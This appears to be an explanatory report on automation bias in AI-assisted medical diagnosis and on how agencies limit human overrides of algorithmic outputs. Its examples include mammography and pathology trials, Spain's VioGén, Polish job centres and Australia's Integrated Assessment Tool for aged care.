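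Anchoring can happen whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose a radiologist would estimate a patient's chance of cancer at 10% without the AI, but settles on 25% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. Seeing the AI's estimate has raised the radiologist's own, which may bring it closer to the truth or further away.

Software that reads heart tracings sometimes reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, in patients who don't have it. A clinician who treats these patients for it makes a commission error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease consultations, describes a study in which clinicians accepted such wrong readings in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

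A radiologist makes an omission error when they pass a mammogram with a visible tumour as normal because the AI marked nothing on it. A hospital could reduce commission errors, in which radiologists act on incorrect marks, by setting its AI to mark only the most suspicious areas. But the AI would then leave more tumours unmarked, and radiologists could overlook them.

Complacency is a way of working rather than an error. A doctor who only glances at an X-ray because the AI has cleared it is complacent even if the patient is healthy, but nobody will notice until the AI misses something. Complacency can also lead to commission errors, as when a doctor accepts a false report of atrial fibrillation without looking at the tracing.

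A commission or omission error counts as automation bias only if the clinician could have avoided it by using other evidence, so researchers need to know what clinicians would have found on their own.

### What a study has to compare

The most direct test is to show clinicians outputs that the researchers know are wrong, and compare their answers with the ones they give on the same cases without output. Some studies compare wrong outputs with right ones instead, which makes the harm look larger. Suppose doctors diagnose 60% of cases correctly unaided, 80% with a right suggestion and 20% with a wrong one. The gap between right and wrong suggestions is 60 percentage points, but 20 of those are the benefit of the right suggestions, so the wrong ones lower accuracy by only 40.

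Studies that use the AI's own mistakes, rather than planted ones, have a different problem. An AI tends to fail on difficult cases, which clinicians might have done badly on anyway. Here too, researchers need clinicians' unaided answers to the same cases.

Even a well-designed comparison may not show that automation caused the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary susceptibility to bad advice, although an AI can offer an opinion on every scan and few clinicians have a colleague who does.

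### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists thought an AI had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

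| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so testing them only with a reliable AI would have shown little difference between them. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how much of each group's drop in accuracy happened because wrong suggestions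 misled them and how much because they lost the help of correct ones.

In a smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers gave these scans the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

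Without the AI, the three groups rated these scans almost identically, so by this measure the inexperienced readers recognised a harmless artery about as well as the others did. The AI's output swayed their ratings more. The change may have been milder than a commission error, since a reader who moves one step up the scale has not diagnosed an aneurysm. Each group had only three readers, so one person who was unusually stubborn or trusting could have changed the result.

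The very experienced readers resisted wrong advice in this study but not in the mammography experiment. One reason might be that the advice in this study was easier to check. A reader can look directly at the artery the AI has marked, but choosing a BI-RADS category requires more judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

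### Cancers the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied omission errors among 10 breast screening readers in the UK's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

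Reading unaided, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. With the AI, they found a median of 39%. The AI's failure to mark these cancers seems to have led readers to miss some that they could have found on their own. Eye-tracking also showed a slight sign of complacency. On these mammograms, the readers' gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it.

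Readers did not simply copy the AI's false alarms. They correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women it had flagged, up from 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the AI but only two did with it, even though the AI displayed three marks of its own.

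All the readers did the unaided round first, and they may have become less willing to call women back for further tests by the second round. This would also have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped to rule this out.

The test also penalised the habit of being reassured by a mammogram the AI has left unmarked, which works well in ordinary screening. Only a few women in every thousand screened have cancer, so a woman the AI clears is almost certainly healthy. In this test, the AI cleared 20 of the 60 women, and 14 of those 20 had cancer.

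An AI's marks can also help radiologists by drawing their attention to real lesions. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. However, marks may also draw attention away from unmarked areas, which does harm when one of those areas contains a tumour.

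### Physicians trained to question AI

Training clinicians to evaluate AI critically might reduce automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

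Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

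These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three cases, the difference on those was about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors didn't affect the rest, the drop on those three cases among physicians who consulted it was closer to 40 points.

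The course did not make these physicians immune to automation bias, but it may still have helped them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. The comparison group also received error-free advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap reflects the lost benefit of correct advice. Reminders at the moment of decision may help even trained physicians. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, trained physicians who saw cues about the AI's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only its recommendations.

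### Better answers and false reliance

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw an AI's advice, to count separately how often the advice helped and how often it harmed. The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They could then change their own answer.

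Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. Of 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. CORA therefore seems to have helped almost five times as often as it harmed, although some physicians might have changed their answers on a second look without any advice.

The ratio depends heavily on how often CORA was right. Physicians started with a wrong answer while CORA had the right one in 171 decisions, and they switched to CORA's answer in 110 of them (64%). They started with the right answer while CORA was wrong in only 48 decisions, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%).

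Unlike a bare score, CORA's answers come with citations, but a passage about the right disease may not support the answer. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and they thought none of the passages supported its answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one passage supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations may have persuaded them, but they rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and physicians who were already convinced may have been more likely to see support for it. Trials that vary the explanation can separate these possibilities.

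### Wrong predictions in lung pathology

The trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears much more reassuring. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases from tissue slides, once with an AI's predictions and once without, four weeks apart. Half of them started with the AI. Accuracy across all eight was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points on average, and the four senior ones gained 4.4.

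The trial produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, each pair made by one pathologist on one case, without and with the AI. The AI was wrong about 15 cases, and all eight pathologists read each case, so 120 pairs involved a wrong prediction. Guo and colleagues counted harm from adopting a wrong prediction only when a pathologist was right without the AI and gave the AI's wrong diagnosis with it. This happened 12 times, or in 0.2% of all pairs.

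The 120 pairs divide as follows:

| Pathologist's diagnosis without the AI | Pathologist's diagnosis with the AI | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Same as the AI's wrong prediction | 81 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Same as the AI's wrong prediction | 12 |
| Right | Right | 22 |

The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 pairs (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the match rate does not by itself show widespread deference. Three of the four diagnostic tasks also had only two possible answers, such as benign or malignant, so any pathologist who made a mistake on a case the AI got wrong necessarily gave the same answer as the AI.

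The AI could lead pathologists away from a right answer only in the 34 of 120 pairs where they had one. They gave up the right answer in 12 of those pairs (35%), the same rate as in the dermatology study, although the two trials give very different impressions.

| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong at first or unaided, AI right: clinician ended up right | 110 of 171 (64%) | 473 of 797 (59%) |
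| Clinician right at first or unaided, AI wrong: clinician ended up wrong | 17 of 48 (35%) | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| How often the clinician was right and the AI wrong | 48 of 736 (6.5%) | 34 of 5,264 (0.6%) |

The main difference is in the last row. Clinicians in the dermatology study had the chance to lose a right answer ten times as often. When they had that chance, clinicians in both studies lost the right answer about a third of the time.

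The exact match is partly luck, because both rates are based on very few decisions, and those in the pathology trial come from at most 15 cases. The pathologists also read the slides with and without the AI four weeks apart, so some of their diagnoses would have changed anyway. In four pairs of readings, they went from wrong to right despite the AI's wrong prediction. They got 34 of the 120 right without the AI and 26 with it.

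The 0.2% is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know how much harm the AI's errors do to patients overall, but the 35% is more informative if the hospital relies on pathologists to catch those errors.

The pathologists made the opposite mistake far more often. In 324 pairs, they were wrong without the AI and still wrong after seeing its correct prediction. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) found something similar among 101 US physicians who wrote treatment plans for real, anonymized patient cases. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had made. Plans that included those recommendations would have been better than either the physicians' actual plans or the AI's.

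### What an average can hide

Suppose readers diagnose 80% of cases correctly without an AI. The AI is right in 90% of cases. With its help, the readers are right 92% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 40% = 86.8%

The hospital sees accuracy improve by almost 7 percentage points. In 1,000 cases, the readers get 108 more right among the 900 where the AI is right, but 40 fewer right among the 100 where it is wrong. Their accuracy on those 100 falls from 80% to 40%, and those are the cases where the hospital most needed someone to disagree with the AI.

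The readers also do worse than the AI would alone. They correct 40 of its 100 mistakes but get 72 cases wrong that it had right. Whether the hospital should keep them depends partly on how serious the different mistakes are. If the 40 they catch are missed cancers and the 72 they add are unnecessary follow-up scans, the readers may be worth keeping.

The halving assumes that readers would normally get 80% right on the cases where the AI fails. In the lung pathology trial, unaided pathologists were right about only 28% of those cases, compared with 83% overall. The AI mostly failed on cases they would have got wrong anyway, so it had fewer chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An AI with the same error rate could do more harm if its errors fell on cases that people would normally get right.

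The average also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the readers in the example always responded to right and wrong outputs in the same way, their overall accuracy would be:

| How often the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|
| 2.3%, as in the trial by Guo and colleagues | 90.8% |
| 10% | 86.8% |
| 23% | 80.0% |
| 30%, as in the test set used by Dratsch and colleagues | 76.4% |
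| 50%, as in the flawed set given to the trained physicians | 66.0% |

In a study, these readers would perform better with the AI if its error rate were below about 23% and worse if it were higher, even though they would behave in exactly the same way. Chanda and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the clinician and the AI disagree, especially those in which the AI is wrong.

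Real readers would probably respond differently at different error rates. Someone who catches three AI mistakes in one morning is likely to check the next output carefully. Wu and colleagues note that when an AI is very accurate, its remaining errors can be more likely to go unnoticed. Experiments with many errors may therefore overestimate how often patients come to harm, but underestimate how likely a clinician is to accept any particular error.

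Automation bias is also more likely when clinicians have a heavy workload, a complex task or little time, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. The trained physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, while a pathologist in the lung trial typically spent about a minute and a half. But the pathologists also had a more accurate AI and a different kind of task, so comparing the two trials cannot isolate the effect of time.

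### From test cases to patients

Experiments with simulated cases can show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong AI outputs, but not how many patients are harmed as a result. A wrong answer in an experiment harms nobody, so clinicians might take more care with a real patient. They also usually have further chances to discover a mistake, such as another test, a colleague's opinion or the patient's next visit. But they might take less care at the end of a long shift, or after months in which the AI has hardly ever been wrong.

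Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis give physicians a fixed description instead of an unfolding consultation. A doctor who sees an AI's suggestion early in a consultation may stop asking questions whose answers would have contradicted it. An experiment that supplies all the facts at the start cannot detect this. Participants could also freely reject the AI's advice, whereas a doctor cannot always reject an insurer's prediction of how long a patient will stay in hospital.

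AI assistance does seem to help on average with many tasks. A 2024 trial described by Sánchez found no clear benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, but *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians using language models did better on average at several kinds of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely.

The strongest evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Sánchez reports that readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. The AI group also had fewer women diagnosed with cancer between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. If readers with AI had overlooked many cancers that it failed to mark, more women in that group should have developed symptoms before their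 next screening.

This makes it unlikely that omission errors caused large net harm in that programme. Readers may still have missed some cancers because of the AI, but found a greater number of extra ones with its help. MASAI also tested only one AI system, which worked well, and not all hospitals have a system that does.

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays, also described by Sánchez, found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. These error rates were higher than those in experiments, which can seem artificially high. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time could not have noticed this. The check did not measure how clinicians responded, so it is unclear how many followed a false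 alert or were reassured when no alert appeared.

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only if they keep the skill to do so. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after. Sánchez warns that the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. If the doctors had become less observant, comparing their work with and without AI after the change would overstate the AI's benefit, because their unaided results would already have declined.

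## Who may override an output, and what an override costs

A doctor who sees that an AI has misread a scan can usually record a different diagnosis. But the rules in a benefits office may require an official to apply an output that seems wrong, or may allow an override but make it so slow that the official rarely has time for one.

### How much authority a reviewer has

Agencies give reviewers roughly four degrees of authority over an output:

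| Authority | What the reviewer may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Apply the output | Australian assessors setting a level of ongoing home support |
| Listed circumstances | Override on grounds the agency has approved | Bernalillo County jail staff, with their 14 approved reasons |
| Reasons or approval | Override on any ground, after explaining why or getting a supervisor's consent | Kentucky judges setting bail |
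| Free | Decide differently without explanation | The US college admissions officers |

A list of approved reasons works for common exceptions because the agency can foresee them, but private information is harder to list. A probation office could accept "recently lost his home" as a reason to supervise a man more closely. It probably wouldn't think to list a job offer from his sister in a town far from his old friends.

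Reviewers who can't change an output may still influence it through the answers they enter. Suppose a form asks whether a woman can climb stairs alone or only with help. If she manages alone only on good days, either answer is defensible. An assessor who thinks the resulting level of support is too low could reopen the form and change the answer. An override would have kept the original answer and recorded the disagreement, but a changed answer looks like ordinary data entry. An agency that forbids overrides may therefore lead some staff to exercise their discretion through data entry, where it is harder to see.

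### Powers that work in only one direction

A reviewer's authority can also depend on whether they want to raise or lower the output. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will do so again. Officers answer a questionnaire, the system assigns one of five risk levels, and the level determines how much protection the woman gets. The Eticas Foundation, a non-profit, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers could raise the level but not lower it. Officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases.

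The restriction makes sense if leaving a woman unprotected is much worse than protecting her unnecessarily. It also makes the 95% acceptance rate hard to interpret. Suppose officers think the level is right in 90 cases out of 100, too low in 5 and too high in 5. They can raise the 5 low levels but can't lower the 5 high ones, so the acceptance rate is 95% even though they disagreed with the system in 10% of cases. Spain moved to a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025, so the audit's figure describes the older system.

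### When disagreeing takes longer than agreeing

A reviewer who is allowed to override any output may still be unable to do so often. Suppose a benefits caseworker has 420 minutes to decide 40 claims. Reading a file takes 8 minutes and accepting the tool's recommendation takes 1, so reading and accepting all 40 takes 360 minutes. An override takes 15 minutes longer than an acceptance, because the caseworker has to write an explanation and wait for a supervisor. The remaining 60 minutes are enough for four overrides.

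If the caseworker disagrees with 10 of the 40 recommendations, six of those objections will never appear in the records. The office will see an override rate of 10%, although the caseworker disagreed with 25% of the recommendations. Making all 10 overrides would take another 90 minutes, which would leave less than 6 minutes to read each file instead of 8. At that speed, the caseworker may miss the facts that justify an override.

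A caseworker may not have enough time to disagree, even when doing so would bring no criticism and the caseworker is certain that a supervisor would approve. This differs from the fear of blame that can make a judge follow a recommendation.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends which immigration cases staff should pursue. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation, but not if they accepted it. The Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation on its merits. These accounts could both be accurate, because an official can consider each case properly and still accept doubtful recommendations because rejecting them takes longer.

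Asking staff to explain an override can show the agency where its tool goes wrong, and it discourages them from departing from the output on a whim or out of prejudice. But asking for reasons only when staff disagree makes acceptance the easier choice, even when the output is wrong. An agency could ask for reasons in every case, but 3 minutes of writing on each of the 40 claims would take 120 minutes, and staff might start pasting in the same sentence. Asking about a random tenth of acceptances would take 12 minutes. The caseworker would have some reason to think about every acceptance, because any of them might need a defence.

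Staff who have broad power to override an output may rarely use it. From 2014, clerks in Polish job centres asked each unemployed person 24 questions, and a computer used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported in 2015 that they had done so in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research group, suggested in 2019 that clerks rarely made changes because they lacked time, feared their superiors' reaction or believed that the computer was objective.

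Jail staff in Bernalillo County could override an output for only 14 reasons, yet they did so about eight times as often as the Polish clerks. The two groups made very different decisions, but the comparison shows that formal authority to override is a poor guide to how often people use it.

We can't tell from the Polish figure how many profiles the clerks thought were wrong. It would be surprising if experienced clerks agreed with profiles based on a 24-question interview 99.4% of the time. The clerks also entered the answers, so they could have influenced some profiles before the computer assigned them, and this would not count as an override. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because parliament had not set out in statute which data the scheme could use, and the government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

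### Targets that tie staff to a prediction

A target can make it harder for staff to override a model's output, even if it isn't a rule about overrides. naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

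For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A case manager who allowed a patient two more days, thinking the patient needed them, would miss the target by a wide margin. If the target applied to the average of many patients, the case manager could allow the two days but would have to shorten other patients' stays by a total of two days. Such a target limits overrides even when each one is permitted. It also makes the prediction look accurate, because staff discharge patients close to the predicted day.

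UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, that the company does not use it to decide coverage, and that physicians make those decisions under the rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Families of patients sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. If these figures are right, the reversal rate is weak evidence of how often the other denials were wrong, because the people who appeal probably have stronger cases than most. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims and let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

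### An assessment that the assessor cannot change

Australia has gone further and removed the power to override in its Support at Home programme, which pays for care that helps older people stay at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then turns them into a classification that sets the level of funding. Another official, the assessment delegate, makes the formal decision.

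The government released internal papers on the algorithm under freedom of information law. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the algorithm's output depends on what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of people with similar abilities. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two parts, but not the regression equations for the third. In an October 2025 email, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". But an assessor with only the Rules could not work out why one person received level 3 and another level 4.

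On 31 October 2025, the day before the new system took effect, the department released a new edition of the assessors' manual. It allowed assessors to override the algorithm only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. If the algorithm put someone on level 3 of ongoing home support, the assessor had to accept level 3. The department made no exception for First Nations people, although it told assessors to consider using culturally appropriate assessment tools.

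The override button remained in the software, but an assessor who used it had to give a reason. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and, as part of managing their contracts, raise any that did not fit its guidance. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while staff got used to the rules. Even so, an organisation might discourage its assessors from making overrides that the manual permits, because the department pays it for assessments. The contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to ANAO, the country's national audit office.

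At a Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what human assessors were for if they could not change the result. The department's Julia Atkinson replied that the delegate checks whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. On this account, the official decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, but does not decide the result.

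That check can catch a wrong answer on the form, but it can't help someone whose needs the algorithm underestimates even when every answer is correct. Assessors can describe unusual circumstances in free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use these notes. Officials told the Senate that assessors valued the notes, which help them write the person's support plan. Information that only the assessor has can therefore affect how the person spends the funding, but not how much they get.

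Whether the law required this is disputed. The department told assessors that rule 81-10 sets the criteria for each classification and leaves no room to approve a different one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule does not mention overrides, and that the parliamentary committee which examined the Rules had seen no suggestion that guidelines would forbid them. But a rule can prohibit overrides without mentioning them. If it assigns everyone who meets certain criteria to level 3, an official who approves level 4 is breaking it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, also read the law as giving assessors no authority to replace the result.

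### The case for removing the override

The department's main argument is that people with the same needs should get the same support. Greg Pugh, a department official, told the Senate that under the old system the outcome could depend on where people lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at level four, the highest, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh said some people got more than they needed, and unspent funds under the old programme had grown to $4 billion.

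These figures suggest a problem but do not measure it well, because an area with older or sicker residents should have more people on level four. To find out how much a person's level depended on the assessor, the department would need to have several assessors rate the same people, or compare areas after adjusting for need.

An algorithm also guarantees the same level only when assessors enter the same answers. If two assessors describe the same woman differently, she can get two different levels. About 24% of assessments take place by phone, where an assessor cannot watch someone get out of a chair. The department could reduce these differences with training, but not by removing the override.

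The other argument is that overrides use money that could support other people. Suppose a programme can pay for 1,000 people at an average of $30,000 each. If assessors raise the funding for 100 of them by $10,000 each, the extra $1 million would have paid for about 33 more people. Assessors meet the person who needs more help, but they don't see the people who will have to wait for it. This is a good reason to control the total cost of overrides but a weaker reason to forbid them, because the programme could give each assessment organisation a small budget for exceptions or require a second clinician's approval.

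### What 22,002 trial assessments could show

The department told assessors who worried about losing their clinical judgment that it had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data.

Taylor Fry's review, which the department released with its other papers, mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. The firm thought it prudent to run any classification system this way for a time before using it to determine funding. It did not analyse the models the department was building, and the review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

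The firm called the possibility that a person would still make the final decision an "important consideration in our review and limitation of our opinion". It therefore accepted the data partly because a person might catch mistakes, and its opinion cannot support using the same data in a system where nobody can catch them.

Another limitation is that the trial, though large, produced little data on some problems. Assessors use some of the tool's questionnaires only with people who seem to need them. They used the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of assessments each, or with fewer than about 660 people. They hardly used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The numbers may be low because few people met the criteria, as Taylor Fry thought likely for the first three scales. But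 an algorithm has less to learn from when a problem is rare in its data, and people with unusual combinations of problems are the most likely to need an override.

The tool combines 11 questionnaires that researchers have validated separately, and their errors compound, according to Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If an assessor used three questionnaires and each was wrong for one person in ten, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong for 27% of people (1 − 0.9³). Some errors would not change the person's funding and some would cancel out, so only a test of the whole system could show how often the final level is wrong.

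The department did collect much more evidence before November 2025 than the trial had provided. It says more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm, EconoTimes reports. But according to evidence at the Senate hearing, the government had already decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, so these later assessments could not have been the basis for the decision. Assessors could also override the tool in an early trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people.

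### Leaving the objection to the client

An older person who disagrees with the classification can ask the department to review it, but must do so in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision. This shifts the work of disagreeing from the assessor to the client. An assessor who noticed a problem during the interview could have recorded an override in minutes. The client may be ill, may not know what level to expect, and has to make the case without the assessor's training.

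Requests for review have risen sharply. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision upheld | 92 | 15% |
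| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not specified | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 requests in which the department either upheld or changed the decision, it changed 59%. At the earlier Senate hearing, officials had reported changes in 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13%. The June figure most comparable to that 13% is 22%, because both are shares of all finalised requests, including any that the client withdrew.

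These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result, and many people with a wrong result never ask. A changed decision could also mean that the assessor had entered a wrong answer, which the department would have had to correct under any system. The figures do show that the first decision was often wrong for people who pursued a review to the end.

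Removing the override also removed a source of information. If assessors could record their disagreements, the department might notice that they often objected to results for people with a particular illness. Officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can worsen very quickly, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. A few months of override records might have revealed the pattern earlier and reduced the harm to patients.

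### Correcting the answers but not the result

The department has since loosened the process without restoring the override. Until June 2026, an assessor could not edit a completed assessment. From 29 June, delegates could send one back for correction, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The assessor could then change the answers and the delegate could compare the old and new results, but the algorithm still set the level.

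This helps someone whose assessor forgot to record a fall, but not someone whose answers were right the first time. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "potential workaround that creates extra inefficiencies".

It may also encourage staff to change answers to get a different level. A delegate who thinks a level is too low cannot alter it, but can return the form and see whether different answers produce a higher one. Most staff would probably not enter answers they knew were false, but many answers are matters of judgment, and an assessor who knows the result will find it harder to judge them neutrally. If this became common, the department would lose some of the consistency it wanted, and its records would be less useful for improving the algorithm.

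### Parliament's attempt to restore the override

The Senate passed a bill to restore the override on 2 July 2026, with the support of the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Senator Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The bill would let a qualified assessor change the result if the tool had "under-identified" a person's needs or priority (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*). It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment if they thought the algorithm had got theirs wrong.

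Like the Spanish police, assessors could then raise the result but not lower it. That would protect people from getting too little care, but the department's concern about cost would remain, because assessors couldn't offset an increase for one client with a reduction for another. The bill's supporters point to individual cases. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These show that mistakes happen, but 150 cases collected by providers, out of a very large number of assessments, can't show how common mistakes are.

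The bill has not become law. Aged Care Insite reports that it stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority. In June the government began a "rapid review" of how the tool sets priorities, but the review did not cover human oversight, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). A Senate committee has been examining Support at Home more broadly, including its effects on First Nations communities and on people moving from the old programme, according to Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program*.

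### The Ombudsman's findings and the route planned for 2027

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. One concern was that assessors could not change results they judged clinically inappropriate. Another was that the public could not find out how answers led to results. The department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

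The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

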